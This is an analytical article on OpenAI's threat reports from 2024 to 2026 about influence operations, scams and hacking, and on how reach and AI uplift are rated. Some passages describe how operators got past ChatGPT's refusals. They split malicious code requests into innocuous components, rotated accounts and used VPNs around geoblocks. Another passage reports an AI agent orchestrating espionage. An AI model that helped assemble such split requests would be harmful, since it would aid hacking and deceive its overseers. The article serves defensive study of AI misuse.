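# OpenAI's threat reports on covert influence operations, scams and hacking, 2024 to 2026

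## How OpenAI investigates misuse and what its reports can show

Since February 2024 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, has published threat reports, which are public accounts of misuse that it found and stopped on its own service. They cover scams, hacking and covert influence operations, which are deceptive attempts to sway opinion or politics while hiding who is behind them. For about two years OpenAI reported much the same finding each time, that operators (the people who run these scams, hacking campaigns and influence operations) used its models to save time but gained little audience or new capability. Then in October 2026 OpenAI rated two influence operations 4 and 5 on a six-point scale of impact, its first high ratings.

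An operation's reach is easily confused with AI's contribution to that reach. Reach means how many real people outside the operation saw, shared or reacted to its content. An operation can reach many people while using a chatbot for little more than paperwork, so measuring its reach does not establish how much of it AI caused.

### The series and its lead investigator

OpenAI began the series on 14 February 2024 with a short notice, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI by state-affiliated threat actors* (2024). Working with Microsoft, the company had closed accounts belonging to five hacking groups, two tied to China and one each to Iran, North Korea and Russia. Its first report on influence operations, *Disrupting deceptive uses of AI by covert influence operations* (2024), followed on 30 May and covered five cases, two from Russia, one each from China and Iran, and one from an Israeli company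 called STOIC.

OpenAI then published longer reports in October 2024, three times in 2025 and in February 2026. These covered hacking as well as influence operations and, later, scams and fake job applicants. OpenAI's running total was more than 20 operations in the October 2024 report, *Influence and cyber operations* (2024), and over 40 networks a year later in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025).

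Since June 2026 OpenAI's reports have been shorter and have covered one or two operations each. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) described two clusters of accounts from China. *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026), published in August, described a single operation built around a supposed think tank. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, published on 8 October, described one Russian and one Iranian operation.

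Ben Nimmo is the principal investigator on the influence cases. According to his biography for OpenAI's *Virtual Event* on the reports, he previously co-founded the Digital Forensic Research Lab at the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank; was the first head of investigations at Graphika, a company that analyses social networks; and was global lead of threat intelligence at Meta. He also devised the scale OpenAI uses to rate its influence cases.

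### From a lead to a ban

An investigation usually starts with a lead, often from outside OpenAI. After Microsoft exposed a set of Iranian websites in August 2024, OpenAI searched for the people behind them among its own users. Meta has supplied several leads. One, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025), concerned an online scam that seems to have come from Cambodia. Another concerned a Russian network aimed at sub-Saharan Africa, which OpenAI then investigated independently, according to Meta, as quoted by ADF Magazine. Outside researchers matter too, since many of the operations had been publicly documented years before their operators tried ChatGPT.

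Next, the investigators work out which accounts belong together. A single prompt seldom proves much, because people also translate texts, fix code and build websites for honest reasons. OpenAI describes much of what it sees as a grey zone in which only the pattern of behaviour reveals an operator. Sometimes investigators can link accounts through technical evidence. In May 2024, a source that OpenAI considered credible warned that SweetSpecter, a suspected Chinese hacking group, was sending OpenAI employees emails with malicious attachments. OpenAI examined the infrastructure behind the emails and found ChatGPT accounts using it to ask about software vulnerabilities. Investigators also look at users' habits. OpenAI grouped one set of accounts because their users wrote in Chinese, kept mainland Chinese office hours and sent prompts at a pace that suggested typing by hand. The company uses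 its own models to sort, translate and summarise the material, which it says has cut some steps from days to minutes.

The investigators then search the open internet for the text, code or images that the model produced for the banned accounts. A match ties a ChatGPT account to a particular post, and the post's public engagement counts show how much attention it got. For the Russian operation that OpenAI named "Bad Grammar", the matches were political comments on the messaging service Telegram. Often the investigators find no match. For example, the Chinese-language users who kept office hours also generated comments in the voice of an English speaker called "Thompson", but OpenAI never found those comments online.

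OpenAI indicates its confidence in an attribution with terms such as "likely", "very likely" and "consistent with". It blocks access from China, Russia and North Korea, so operators there use virtual private networks to disguise their location, and investigators rely on other clues. For example, OpenAI noticed a reference to Germany's "Svetofor coalition" on the supposed think tank's website. *Svetofor* means "traffic light" in Russian and some other Slavic languages, and a German or English writer would be unlikely to use it for what Germans call the traffic-light coalition.

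Such clues can identify the users' country with fair confidence without showing who employs them. In one of the June 2026 cases, the prompts were full of terms from Chinese police work, but OpenAI could not establish which institution the users worked for. A hacking case involved Korean-language prompts, activity that fitted East Asian time zones, and overlaps with a security firm's findings on North Korea, but OpenAI itself declined to attribute the activity to North Korea.

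Finally, OpenAI bans the accounts and shares its evidence with other companies, which can reveal things that neither side knew. After OpenAI shared what it had found about the operation behind the Iranian websites that Microsoft had identified, Meta confirmed that the operation's Instagram account was linked to a 2021 Iranian campaign aimed at Scotland. Nobody had publicly connected the two before.

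OpenAI writes up most cases under the headings actor, behaviour and completions, followed by an assessment of impact. This adapts Graphika's "ABC" framework, in which the C stands for content, and suits OpenAI because its special knowledge is of what its model produced. OpenAI has argued that this lets it see a middle stage of an operation, because operators use ChatGPT after they have acquired email addresses and social media accounts but before they publish anything. Email providers can see the earlier stage, and social media platforms can see the later one.

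That description is fair for the 2024 cases but fits the Russian case of October 2026 less well. According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the Russian operators mostly used ChatGPT to write reports to their superiors, which gave OpenAI the operators' own account of the whole operation.

### The Breakout Scale

Researchers who expose an influence operation rarely know what it was meant to achieve, so they cannot easily tell whether it worked. Nimmo, in *The Breakout Scale*, a paper he wrote for the Brookings Institution in 2020, proposed rating operations by something that outsiders can observe, namely where the content travels. At the time he was director of investigations at Graphika, and Brookings' *Ben Nimmo on influence operations and the Breakout Scale* presents it as an advantage that analysts need not measure any change in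 the behaviour of the people targeted. There are six categories:

1. The content spreads within one community on one platform.
2. It spreads either in one community across several platforms, or across several communities on one platform.
3. It spreads across several platforms and reaches several communities.
4. It breaks out of social media, and mainstream media amplify it.
5. Celebrities, political candidates or other high-profile people amplify it.
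6. It triggers a policy response or some other concrete action, or it includes a call for violence.

In its reports, OpenAI usually describes Category Two as activity on several platforms that has not spread to authentic communities. This description emphasizes whether real people picked up the material.

The scale's categories depend on the kinds of boundaries an operation's content crosses, not the size of its audience, so one careless newspaper article can raise an operation to Category Four even if few people read it. *Towards A New Toolkit for Measuring AI-Enabled Influence Operations* argues that the scale suits operations that aim to go viral but misses those that don't need wide exposure, such as fake personas that slowly befriend people or settle into a community. The paper quotes Anthropic, a rival AI company, which came to the same view in April 2025 after it caught a firm using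 Anthropic's model Claude to run influence campaigns for clients. None of the six category definitions mentions AI, so a rating helps show how far an operation reached but not what AI contributed.

### "Stop News": a rating and its correction

One Russian case shows the whole procedure, including a mistake. The investigation in OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2024) began with traces that Meta had published in its threat report for the second quarter of that year, which led to a cluster of ChatGPT accounts writing in English, French and Russian. The English and French articles appeared on websites posing as news outlets in Britain and Africa, and short comments were posted on X. The Russian text was advertising, including replies to customer reviews of firms around St Petersburg. OpenAI judged the activity as a whole to be consistent with the work of a marketing company.

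The operation attracted little attention on social media. Most of its X accounts had followers in the double digits, and Meta counted 2,100 followers in total on Facebook and Instagram. OpenAI gave it a higher rating, Category Three, because of a set of "information partnerships". Notices on the websites of a Welsh school, a Yorkshire church and a Californian association of chambers of commerce announced cooperation with the fake outlets. OpenAI acknowledged that it did not know how these partnerships had come about, but took them as evidence that real people were engaging with the operation.

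VIGINUM, the French state agency that tracks foreign digital interference, and independent researchers then studied the operation and found that the partnerships were probably fictional. The operators seem to have exploited technical flaws in the organisations' websites to add the notices without the administrators' knowledge. A year after its first account, OpenAI accepted this and lowered the rating to Category Two in *Operation “Stop News”* (2025), which also covered a new round of bans.

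The follow-up also gave fuller figures. The operation's main X account for Africa had 172 followers in August 2025, and none of its posts had more than four retweets. A YouTube channel and a TikTok channel, each fronted by an AI-generated newsreader, had about 1,900 followers apiece. The TikTok channel had 5,855 likes on 56 videos, with between 87 and 63,300 views per video. The YouTube channel had about 255,000 views across 50 videos, an average of about 5,100. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had re-shared the YouTube videos or that news media had cited them, so even with that many views the operation was well within Category Two. VIGINUM likewise found few views for the Africa-facing sites, according to Bukedde's *Russia covertly targeted Africans with AI-generated posts*.

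OpenAI's mistake was to take some public web pages at face value; nothing suggests that it misread its account data. VIGINUM could find the mistake because outside agencies can examine public web pages. It would have been much harder for VIGINUM to find an error about who held the accounts or what they asked ChatGPT to do.

### Caught operators, chosen cases

OpenAI can describe only the operators it catches, and careless ones are presumably easier to catch. Some operators in its first report on influence operations had published ChatGPT's refusal messages on their own websites and social media accounts. These cases can't show how more careful operators fare.

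OpenAI also chooses what to publish. It called the cases in its October 2024 report a sample, and its October 2025 total counts only networks it had disrupted and reported, so the number it banned without reporting is unknown. The doubling of the total from 20 to 40 could reflect more abuse, better detection or more reporting. None of these numbers gives a rate of misuse. The closest figure is OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to identify scams up to three times more often than scammers use it to run them, but that ratio could be the same whether scams on the service were rare or common.

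OpenAI's threat reports also lack a baseline for comparison. In May 2024 OpenAI wrote that its models let operators produce more text, with fewer language errors, than they could have managed alone. That is plausible, but nobody ran the same operation without the model to check. *Maps Without Destinations* (2026), by SKEMA Publika, the think tank of a French business school, argues that a rigorous assessment of digital influence has to measure a change in behaviour against a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened without the operation. A company watching live accounts could hardly meet that standard, but the threat reports would need two such comparisons: one to measure an operation's effect on its audience, and one to measure uplift, meaning what an operator can do with AI that they could not do, or not as well or as cheaply, without it.

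OpenAI also cannot see what operators do with other companies' models. It could not confirm which company's tools made the "Stop News" videos. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a covert operation against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the same user later had it edit status reports, which suggested that the operation had gone ahead without ChatGPT's help. If the user had edited the reports elsewhere, OpenAI would have known only about the refused request.

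The security technologist Bruce Schneier (2025), in *Report on the Malicious Uses of AI*, called such reports a brief window because he expected that within a year operators would run models on their own machines, where no company can watch them. So far he has been about half right. The Chinese effort against critics at home and abroad relied on locally deployed models, especially Chinese ones. Yet in June 2026 OpenAI was still banning operators in China who had used ChatGPT to attack American AI policy, and it could not say why they had chosen ChatGPT.

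Even when it investigates activity on its own service, OpenAI often relies on what operators write about themselves. In a romance scam aimed at Indonesian men, the scammers' messages implied that they were pursuing hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI could not verify either claim. Operators' reports to their bosses are also unreliable, since people exaggerate in them. NPR notes that the Russian operators in the October 2026 case took credit for events they had not caused.

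Outsiders cannot inspect the prompts, the account records or the reasoning that links one account to another. Nimmo also applies his own scale to his employer's cases, and a low rating makes OpenAI's product look harmless. OpenAI had a more direct interest in the June 2026 cases. One network had spread false claims that ChatGPT user data had leaked, and the other had campaigned against the data centres that AI companies depend on. OpenAI put the first in Category One, the lowest, but still called the targeting of itself and of data centres significant. The high ratings of October 2026 do not flatter the company either. If OpenAI's interests bias the reports, they probably affect the choice of cases and the emphasis given to them more than the ratings, and outsiders have nothing to compare those choices with.

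Outsiders can check the public part of each case. OpenAI prints screenshots of posts and often names websites; for "Stop News" it listed four domains. For the supposed think tank, OpenAI reviewed 36 articles credited to its experts, found that 34 were copies, and linked to some of the originals, so readers can repeat part of the check. Journalists made similar checks on the Iranian operation of October 2026. NBC News, cited by NPR, counted at least 21 articles in the Middle East Monitor by four of the operation's invented authors. But public evidence can disappear. The Middle East Monitor has since removed the authors' pages, and X appears to have suspended a group of accounts whose posts OpenAI had used to tie the story about leaked ChatGPT data to one of its June 2026 cases.

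## Influence operations: how they used AI and how far they reached

The table lists OpenAI's main influence cases by the date it reported them. "No high rating" means OpenAI did not rate the operation 4 or above on the Breakout Scale.

| Reported | Operation | Origin | Main use of the model | Breakout category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | "Bad Grammar" and four others | Russia, China, Iran, Israel | Comments, articles, fixing code | None above 2 |
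| October 2024 | Four networks that touched on elections | Iran, Rwanda and elsewhere | Comments and articles | 2 |
| February 2025 | "Sponsored Discontent" | China | Spanish articles, English comments | No high rating |
| June 2025 | "Sneer Review" | China | Posts, replies, internal documents | No high rating |
| February 2026 | "Cyber Special Operations" | China | Editing status reports | No high rating |
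| June 2026 | "Data Center Bandwagon" | China | Comments and images | Not rated |
| June 2026 | "Tech and Tariffs" | China | Comments and cartoons | 1 |
| August 2026 | International Burke Institute | Russia | Promotional posts | 3 (low end) |
| October 2026 | "Bogus Bylines" | Iran | Polishing articles, pitching to editors, comments | 4 for articles, 2 for comments |
| October 2026 | "Dark Clark" | Russia | Internal reports | 5 |

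### 2024: small audiences and a popular hoax

"Bad Grammar", a Russian network, posted many comments on Telegram about politics in the United States and Moldova. Its operators used OpenAI's models to write the comments and debug the program that posted them automatically, according to the public broadcaster KQED. They were among the operators who carelessly posted the models' refusals. Spamouflage, a Chinese network, used the models to fix code for a website aimed at dissidents. Some of its posts got replies only from its own fake accounts. The other three operations in the May 2024 report were Doppelganger, a second Russian effort to weaken support for Ukraine; STOIC, the Israeli company, whose fake accounts posed as Jewish students and African Americans, among others; and IUVM, an Iranian outlet.

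OpenAI put IUVM in Category Two even though the operation had few followers left. Being on several platforms is enough for that rating, however small the audience. The FBI had seized IUVM's domains, and social media companies had repeatedly removed its accounts. The Atlas News (2024) reports that the remaining accounts had 360 followers in all: 10 on TikTok, 76 on VKontakte and 274 on Odnoklassniki (the last two are Russian social networks).

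OpenAI's October 2024 report counted four networks that had produced at least some content about 2024 elections in the United States, Rwanda, India and the European Union. One was the Iranian network behind the websites Microsoft had exposed. OpenAI rated all four in Category Two and saw no sign that any had gone viral or built a lasting audience, though many people had expected AI to disrupt that year's major elections.

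A hoax about AI drew more attention than any genuine use of AI in the October report. A post on X seemed to come from an automated account that had run out of ChatGPT credits and accidentally published its instructions, written in Russian, to argue in favour of Donald Trump. OpenAI concluded that the post was a fake. The attention it drew reflects people's appetite for stories about AI trolls, but isn't evidence of how common such trolls were.

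### 2025 and early 2026: planted articles and office work

"Sponsored Discontent" was an early case of an operation getting AI-written text into real news outlets. Axios' *OpenAI finds new Chinese influence campaigns using its tools* (2025) reports that its operators used ChatGPT to write anti-American news articles in Spanish, as well as English comments attacking the Chinese dissident Cai Xia. They then placed the articles in Latin American outlets.

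This operation looks like a candidate for Category Four, which covers content that mainstream media amplify, but OpenAI gave no operation that rating until 2026. The operation's name suggests a possible reason, which is that the operators may have paid for the space. If so, the outlets sold advertising, which is different from an editor choosing to run a piece. If editors accepted even some of the articles on merit, the high ratings of October 2026 were less of a change than they seem.

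"Sneer Review" worked mainly on social media. Its operators often generated both a post and the replies to it, to make it look like a real conversation. They used the same tactic on a larger scale against a Taiwanese game in which players try to defeat the Chinese Communist Party. They used ChatGPT to write critical comments about the game, and then a long article claiming it had met a widespread backlash.

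The same people also had ChatGPT write a performance review describing how they had built and run the operation. OpenAI found that the network's public behaviour closely matched the procedures in the review, according to Michigan Public's *OpenAI takes down covert operations tied to China and other countries* (2025). So operators' internal documents can be accurate, at least about methods.

Such documents were the main evidence in the February 2026 case, in which ChatGPT refused to help a user linked to Chinese law enforcement plan a smear campaign against Japan's prime minister. The same user later had ChatGPT edit status reports describing a much wider programme, which its staff called "cyber special operations". According to OpenAI's later summary, the programme included harassing dissidents, impersonating Americans, working with online influencers and running fake accounts on several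 platforms. The status reports are good evidence of ambition and organisation but much weaker evidence of reach, because a list of an office's activities doesn't show whether anyone outside noticed them.

### June 2026: campaigns against the AI industry

The two Chinese campaigns that OpenAI reported in June 2026 concerned OpenAI's own business. OpenAI traced one of them, "Data Center Bandwagon", to what was probably the social media team of a private Chinese technology company that had provincial governments as clients. Posing as Americans, the operators posted comments and images on X blaming data centres for higher electricity bills. For instance, they asked OpenAI's models for comic strips about a grid operator's capacity auction, in which power companies bid to guarantee future supply. They posted such material next to links to genuine news stories about the auctions.

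The operators also used ChatGPT to write code for automating logins on several platforms and to polish a work report on how to build believable Facebook personas and combine ordinary posts with paid advertising. ChatGPT refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as "Teacher Li".

OpenAI gave this campaign no Breakout category, but said it had found no evidence of "meaningful breakout". It put another campaign, "Tech and Tariffs", in Category One. The operators of "Tech and Tariffs" generated comments and cartoons accusing the United States of trying to dominate world technology. They asked for cartoons that showed President Trump and left out China's leader, Xi Jinping. Most of the posts got little or no engagement, and one user called the accounts a "water army", a Chinese term for coordinated accounts that flood a platform.

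OpenAI also tied "Tech and Tariffs" to a set of X accounts claiming that ChatGPT had leaked their data. The evidence for this link is weaker than usual because none of those accounts appeared to have posted text from OpenAI's models, so OpenAI relied on public behaviour rather than on ChatGPT use, which it is best placed to see. There is still reasonable evidence of coordination, since the accounts reposted material from the campaign and accounts from both groups quoted the same unrelated post within a few hours.

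OpenAI's commercial interest may be a reason to have less confidence in these findings. The company needs data centres, and real opposition to them is costly for the industry. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted at least 36 American projects blocked or delayed between May 2024 and June 2025, according to The Executive Brief's *OpenAI says China-linked accounts stoked US data-centre backlash over electricity prices*. A company in OpenAI's position would benefit if people associated that opposition with Beijing.

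OpenAI's finding that the campaigns drew little engagement is the most credible part of its account, because evidence of a successful Chinese campaign would have served the company better. OpenAI didn't measure changes in opinion, but posts that almost nobody saw probably changed few minds. It also acknowledged that the debate was legitimate and that the operators were exploiting existing concerns.

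OpenAI's emphasis deserves more suspicion. It called data centres a foundation of American technological leadership and economic growth, which is an argument for building them rather than a finding from the banned accounts. Nothing in either case suggests that Chinese operators created the opposition to data centres or noticeably added to it.

### August 2026: a think tank made of other people's work

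The International Burke Institute claimed to be an expert community based in Israel. Its website offered research papers, a list of distinguished experts and a "sovereignty index" that favoured Russia. Almost all of the papers OpenAI sampled were copies, some under the wrong name. A paper on migration policy appeared next to the name and photograph of an Australian professor of food chemistry.

Outside checks found that the institute's list of experts included at least three current and former experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, none of whom had heard of the institute. Fortune (2026) found that one listed author learned of her supposed affiliation only when its reporter called, and that others had died before the institute existed. The institute maintained that it was a legitimate think tank. OpenAI found signs that a few real people in Israel had represented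 the institute at conferences and in article submissions, but could not establish how they were connected to the operators in Russia.

AI played a minor part in this. OpenAI's models did not write the papers or the country reports. The Russian operators used ChatGPT mostly to write social media posts promoting the website and replies asking real Substack users to follow the institute. One operator also used it to write German posts for a Telegram channel called "Lahme Ente" ("lame duck"), and another used it to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels aimed at several countries.

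OpenAI put the operation at the lower end of Category Three, which requires some sign that real communities picked up the content. The posts had few views and the institute's own accounts had few subscribers, so the rating seems to depend on the Telegram channels, which generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. ChatGPT's only known contribution to most of those channels was a logo. Follower counts are also weak evidence of reach, because followers may be fake or may never read a post.

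### "Bogus Bylines": seven journalists who did not exist

The Iranian operation of October 2026 targeted editors. From July 2025, its operators used seven invented names to pitch articles about the conflict between the United States and Iran. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI found almost 100 articles that about a dozen outlets had published or republished. The operators used ChatGPT to improve the articles, write the pitches, draft internal reports and generate batches of comments in English and Persian. OpenAI thought they were probably a commercial firm working for a client, but could not identify the firm or the client.

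OpenAI rated the two halves of the operation separately, giving the articles a 4 and the comments a 2, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI based the 4 on the criterion that mainstream media amplify the content. "Mainstream" is a generous term for the outlets, which OpenAI described as small to medium publications, mostly on international affairs.

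One of the personas published in the community section of Daily Kos, a progressive American site. NPR pointed out that anyone can post there without staff review, so the Middle East Monitor, which also published the operation's articles, is a better example of Category Four.

The operators clearly got articles past some editors, but it is unclear how many people read them, and it may not have been many. One outlet had nearly 2 million Facebook followers, but we don't know how many of them saw anything by the fake journalists. *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026) reports that the articles often drew few comments or reactions on social media.

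### "Dark Clark": a real research centre with a fake director

The Russian operation took its name from "Mia Clark", the invented head of the Social Research Center. The centre presented itself as a research platform on the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. The operators used the Clark persona to hire, pay and direct local researchers. OpenAI believes the researchers did not know they were working for Russians. Lautman (2026), in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network*, reports that OpenAI identified more than 60 articles from the centre, many containing original research. Unlike the Burke Institute, this front organisation did much of what it claimed to do.

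The operators' cruder work had more visible results. They used ChatGPT to produce fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. During protests in Bolivia in May 2026, they released a fake recording in which a supposed employee of the state water company warned that the government was about to cut off water to La Paz. The government denied it. In Ecuador, the operators spread fake audio of the Ukrainian consul insulting Ecuadorians, and the fact-checking outlet Lupa Media debunked a TikTok video claiming that the government was using shell companies to recruit citizens to fight for Ukraine. Johnson notes that the denials and fact-checks appear to be responses to the operation.

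According to NPR, OpenAI considered the operation, rated 5, its widest-reaching case because a political figure had responded in public to one of its campaigns. In May 2026, by their own account, the operators wrote to schools in Peru from an email address that imitated a Lima education authority. They told the schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a nationalist leader whom some Ukrainians admire but many Poles revile because his movement killed Poles and Jews in the Second World War. The Peruvian outlet Extra reported on one such event. The story then reached the Polish press, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament suggested banning people who professed support for Bandera from entering the country.

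This technically fits Category Five, which requires amplification by a celebrity, a candidate or another high-profile person. But one politician's reaction to one news report is weak evidence for the second-highest rating on the scale. A case could also be made for Category Six, which includes "some other concrete action", because a school event is a concrete action.

Both ratings depend on the Russians having caused the event. OpenAI accepted that they had, calling it "the Russian fake", and confirmed that matching stories had appeared in the press. But those stories would have appeared whether the operators set up the event or just read about it and claimed credit, so they don't show who caused it. Photographs that the schools supposedly sent back would be better evidence, but Lautman traces those to the operators' reports as well.

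The same operators also took credit for things they had not done, including a fabricated story that Argentina's president, Javier Milei, had bought Cartier collars for his dogs, and anti-Milei graffiti in Buenos Aires. Earlier investigators had linked both to Politology, a Russian network that grew out of the operations of the late Yevgeny Prigozhin, founder of the Wagner mercenary group.

The overlap might mean that the operators were boasting about a rival's work, or that they belonged to Politology themselves. They asked ChatGPT about Politology far more often than about any other Russian organisation, but OpenAI could not determine whether the same people were behind both. Other investigators had found in July 2026 that Politology was paying for ChatGPT and Claude subscriptions in the Central African Republic, but they did not connect those accounts to "Dark Clark".

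### How much of the reach came from AI

The "Dark Clark" operators used ChatGPT mainly for internal paperwork, which didn't spread the story of a school event in Lima to Warsaw. The story spread because of a forged email, newspapers looking for a controversy and an old quarrel between Poles and Ukrainians. People could have spread it the same way in 2015. Antoniuk quotes OpenAI's view that both October operations "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age".

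AI probably contributed something. The operators, Russian speakers working in Spanish, also used ChatGPT to translate and edit. Their Spanish-speaking employees thought they were doing honest research, so the operators could hardly ask them to script a fake recording about the water supply. A chatbot could do that work without anyone else learning the secret. A bilingual accomplice could have done it too, so AI made the work cheaper and easier to hide more than it added a new capability.

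The argument for uplift is stronger in the Iranian case, even though its rating is lower. Darren Linvill, who co-directs the Media Forensics Hub at Clemson University, told NPR that AI was more than a shortcut for these operators because it gave them language authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish. He thinks a similar Iranian operation would have struggled much more a few years ago. This is plausible, since clumsy English gives an editor an easy reason to reject a pitch. But it is an expert's judgement, not a measurement, and nobody knows how the same articles would have fared with a competent human editor in place of ChatGPT.

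The Iranians used the same chatbot for articles and for comments, but the articles scored a 4 and the comments a 2. Fluent text can't explain the difference, since both had it. The articles also had an editor's acceptance, which AI may well have helped the Iranians get, and an outlet's existing readers. Across the 30 covert influence operations it has exposed, OpenAI likewise finds that those that get content into real media tend to travel further than those that rely on fake accounts.

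The jump from low ratings to a 4 and a 5 may reflect what operators disclosed to ChatGPT rather than an increase in the effectiveness of AI-assisted operations. OpenAI's usual search for matching text was very unlikely to connect a school event in Peru with a ChatGPT user in Russia. The connection came to light because the operators had ChatGPT write up the event. Earlier operators may have had similar successes without describing them to a chatbot, in which case OpenAI would have rated them on their comments alone.

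## Scams and hacking: how much the models helped

Success is easier to measure in scams and hacking than in influence operations, because victims lose money or data. But OpenAI can rarely see those losses, since the payment or break-in happens outside ChatGPT. Its reports are better evidence of which parts of the work operators used the model for than of what victims lost.

### Scams: the ping, the zing and the sting

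OpenAI divides a scam into three stages. The "ping" is the first contact, such as a text message or an advert. In the "zing", the scammer stirs up an emotion, such as attraction, excitement about easy money, or alarm, to make the target easier to manipulate. In the "sting", the scammer takes the money. OpenAI introduced these terms in June 2025 to describe "Wrong Number", a scam probably run from Cambodia. An OpenAI investigator had happened to receive one of the scam's text messages.

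"Wrong Number" was a task scam, which offers people well-paid trivial work and then makes them pay to collect their earnings. ChatGPT wrote some of the opening messages. The scammers offered more than $5 for a single TikTok like, although some online sellers charge under $10 for a thousand. In most of their prompts, though, they asked ChatGPT to translate conversations between Chinese and other languages, including German and Kinyarwanda. At least once, they also asked it to write an entire group chat in which invented workers discussed their earnings. The scammers eventually demanded deposits that could reach several hundred dollars. Some "employees" demanded refunds, so at least a few people had evidently paid, but OpenAI could not say how many.

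In February 2025, OpenAI reported an investment-romance scam that also appeared to come from Cambodia. Posing as young women, the scammers often made first contact by commenting about golf on social media posts by men who seemed to be over 40, many of them in medical jobs. ChatGPT wrote these comments, but the scammers used it more often to translate the chats that followed, sometimes in the voice of a flirtatious young woman. Eventually the "woman" would boast of her investment profits and steer the man towards a trading app. If he tried to withdraw his gains, he had to pay a fee first. Some conversations mentioned single transactions of thousands of dollars, though OpenAI could not see whether the money had moved. Others ended with the target calling it a scam.

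A year later, scammers were automating more of the conversation. "Date Bait", the scam aimed at Indonesian men, began with paid adverts for a fake dating agency, written with ChatGPT's help. The adverts led to an AI chatbot posing as a receptionist. On Telegram, the scam combined further automation with human staff who used ChatGPT, and a "mentor" pressed the target to pay for a series of "missions". The scammers also used ChatGPT to produce daily reports that gave each target a "kill" value, the amount they hoped to extract at the end.

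OpenAI wrote in one place that the "Date Bait" scam was likely defrauding hundreds of victims a month, but in its impact assessment it mentioned only hundreds of targets, many of whom may never have paid. A caption also gives the value of one demand, for 20.5 million rupiah, as $12,000, but the sum is worth about $1,200.

"False Witness", a scam described in the same February 2026 report, preyed on people who had already lost money to a scam. At least six fake law firms offered to recover the money. The scammers promised to charge nothing until they had succeeded, then asked for fees in advance, including a 15% "service fee". They again used ChatGPT most often for translation, but also to make fake bar association cards and to write confidentiality agreements meant to discourage victims from seeking outside help. The scammers' messages suggested that individual victims had lost thousands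 of dollars, but OpenAI could not verify this. The FBI and a law firm that the scammers had impersonated issued public warnings about the scam, which is outside evidence that it was real.

OpenAI concluded in October 2025 that all the scam operations it had banned that year used AI mainly to work faster and on a larger scale. This may understate the value of translation. A Chinese-speaking scammer who can use AI to chat in Japanese can reach victims without a bilingual accomplice, which counts as uplift even if the script is decades old. OpenAI also thinks the way scammers reach their targets plays a significant role in a scam's success, however much AI they use, although it admits that its evidence is too fragmentary for reliable comparisons.

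People also use ChatGPT to spot scams, up to three times as often as scammers use it to run them, according to OpenAI's October 2025 report. The report doesn't explain how OpenAI calculated this ratio or whether it counted messages, conversations or users, and it gives only the top of the range. Attempts to spot scams are also much easier to count, because someone who pastes in a suspicious text and asks whether it is a scam makes their purpose obvious, while a scammer who wants a sentence translated looks like any other user. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the ratio is probably too high.

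According to the same report, people use the models to spot scams millions of times a month. If OpenAI counted both kinds of use in the same way, and spotting scams is at most three times as common as using the models for scams, then people use them for scams at least several hundred thousand times a month.

### Fake job applicants

OpenAI's reports of February and June 2025 also describe people who used ChatGPT to apply for remote technology jobs under false identities. Their methods matched schemes that others have attributed to North Korea, which raises money from the wages, but OpenAI could not determine the applicants' nationality. ChatGPT wrote résumés and cover letters, helped create fake referees and suggested answers to interview questions. By June the operators were trying to automate the writing of résumés tailored to each job. They also looked for people in the United States to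 receive company laptops, so that someone elsewhere could operate them.

Some applicants seem to have got the jobs. They then had ChatGPT write code, draft messages to colleagues and invent excuses for avoiding video calls. The help seems to have done more than save time, because a model that can answer a technical question during an interview may get someone hired who would otherwise have failed. But OpenAI could not assess how often the schemes worked, and nobody knows how many of these applicants could have done the job without help.

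### Hacking in 2024 and 2025

SweetSpecter, the group that had targeted OpenAI's employees, asked for help with debugging, information about software flaws, and subjects that would interest government workers. OpenAI's security systems blocked the group's malicious emails before they reached staff inboxes. CyberAv3ngers, a group reportedly affiliated with Iran's Revolutionary Guards, specialises in attacks on industrial equipment, including water systems. It asked about such equipment and about published vulnerabilities. OpenAI noted that many of these questions could once have been answered with a search engine.

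The groups in the October 2025 report asked for more help with programming. Russian-speaking criminals worked on software for stealing passwords and controlling other people's computers. Korean-language users worked on malware and drafted phishing emails, which trick people into revealing passwords or opening harmful files. Chinese-language users wrote phishing emails in several languages and developed their own tools. Their activity overlapped with that of known groups that had targeted Taiwan's semiconductor industry and American think tanks.

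OpenAI repeatedly concluded that its models had given hackers no novel capability, meaning nothing they could not have got from public sources. This leaves open whether the models made individual hackers more capable, because a model can walk a hacker through a public technique that he could not have used on his own.

The finding also depends on partial evidence, because many of the requests look innocent on their own. When the Russian-speaking criminals openly asked for malicious code, ChatGPT refused. They asked instead for components that also have legitimate uses, and probably assembled them elsewhere. Another Russian speaker, whose malware OpenAI called "ScopeCreep", used a new account for each small improvement to the program, then abandoned that account. OpenAI detected this operation and worked with the site hosting the malware to remove it. More often, OpenAI could examine only the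 parts its models had supplied, not the finished tool.

In October 2024 OpenAI linked its finding to the abilities of GPT-4o, its main model at the time. OpenAI did not think GPT-4o had materially advanced the exploitation of real-world vulnerabilities. There was little reason to expect the finding to hold for later models.

### Hacking by AI agents

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored group using its models for espionage. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) described the operation as a fundamental shift, with AI running much of the attack. OpenAI again reported no novel capability weeks after Anthropic detected the group. Google reviewed the activity of state-backed hackers and influence operators in late 2025 and had not observed any "breakthrough capabilities".

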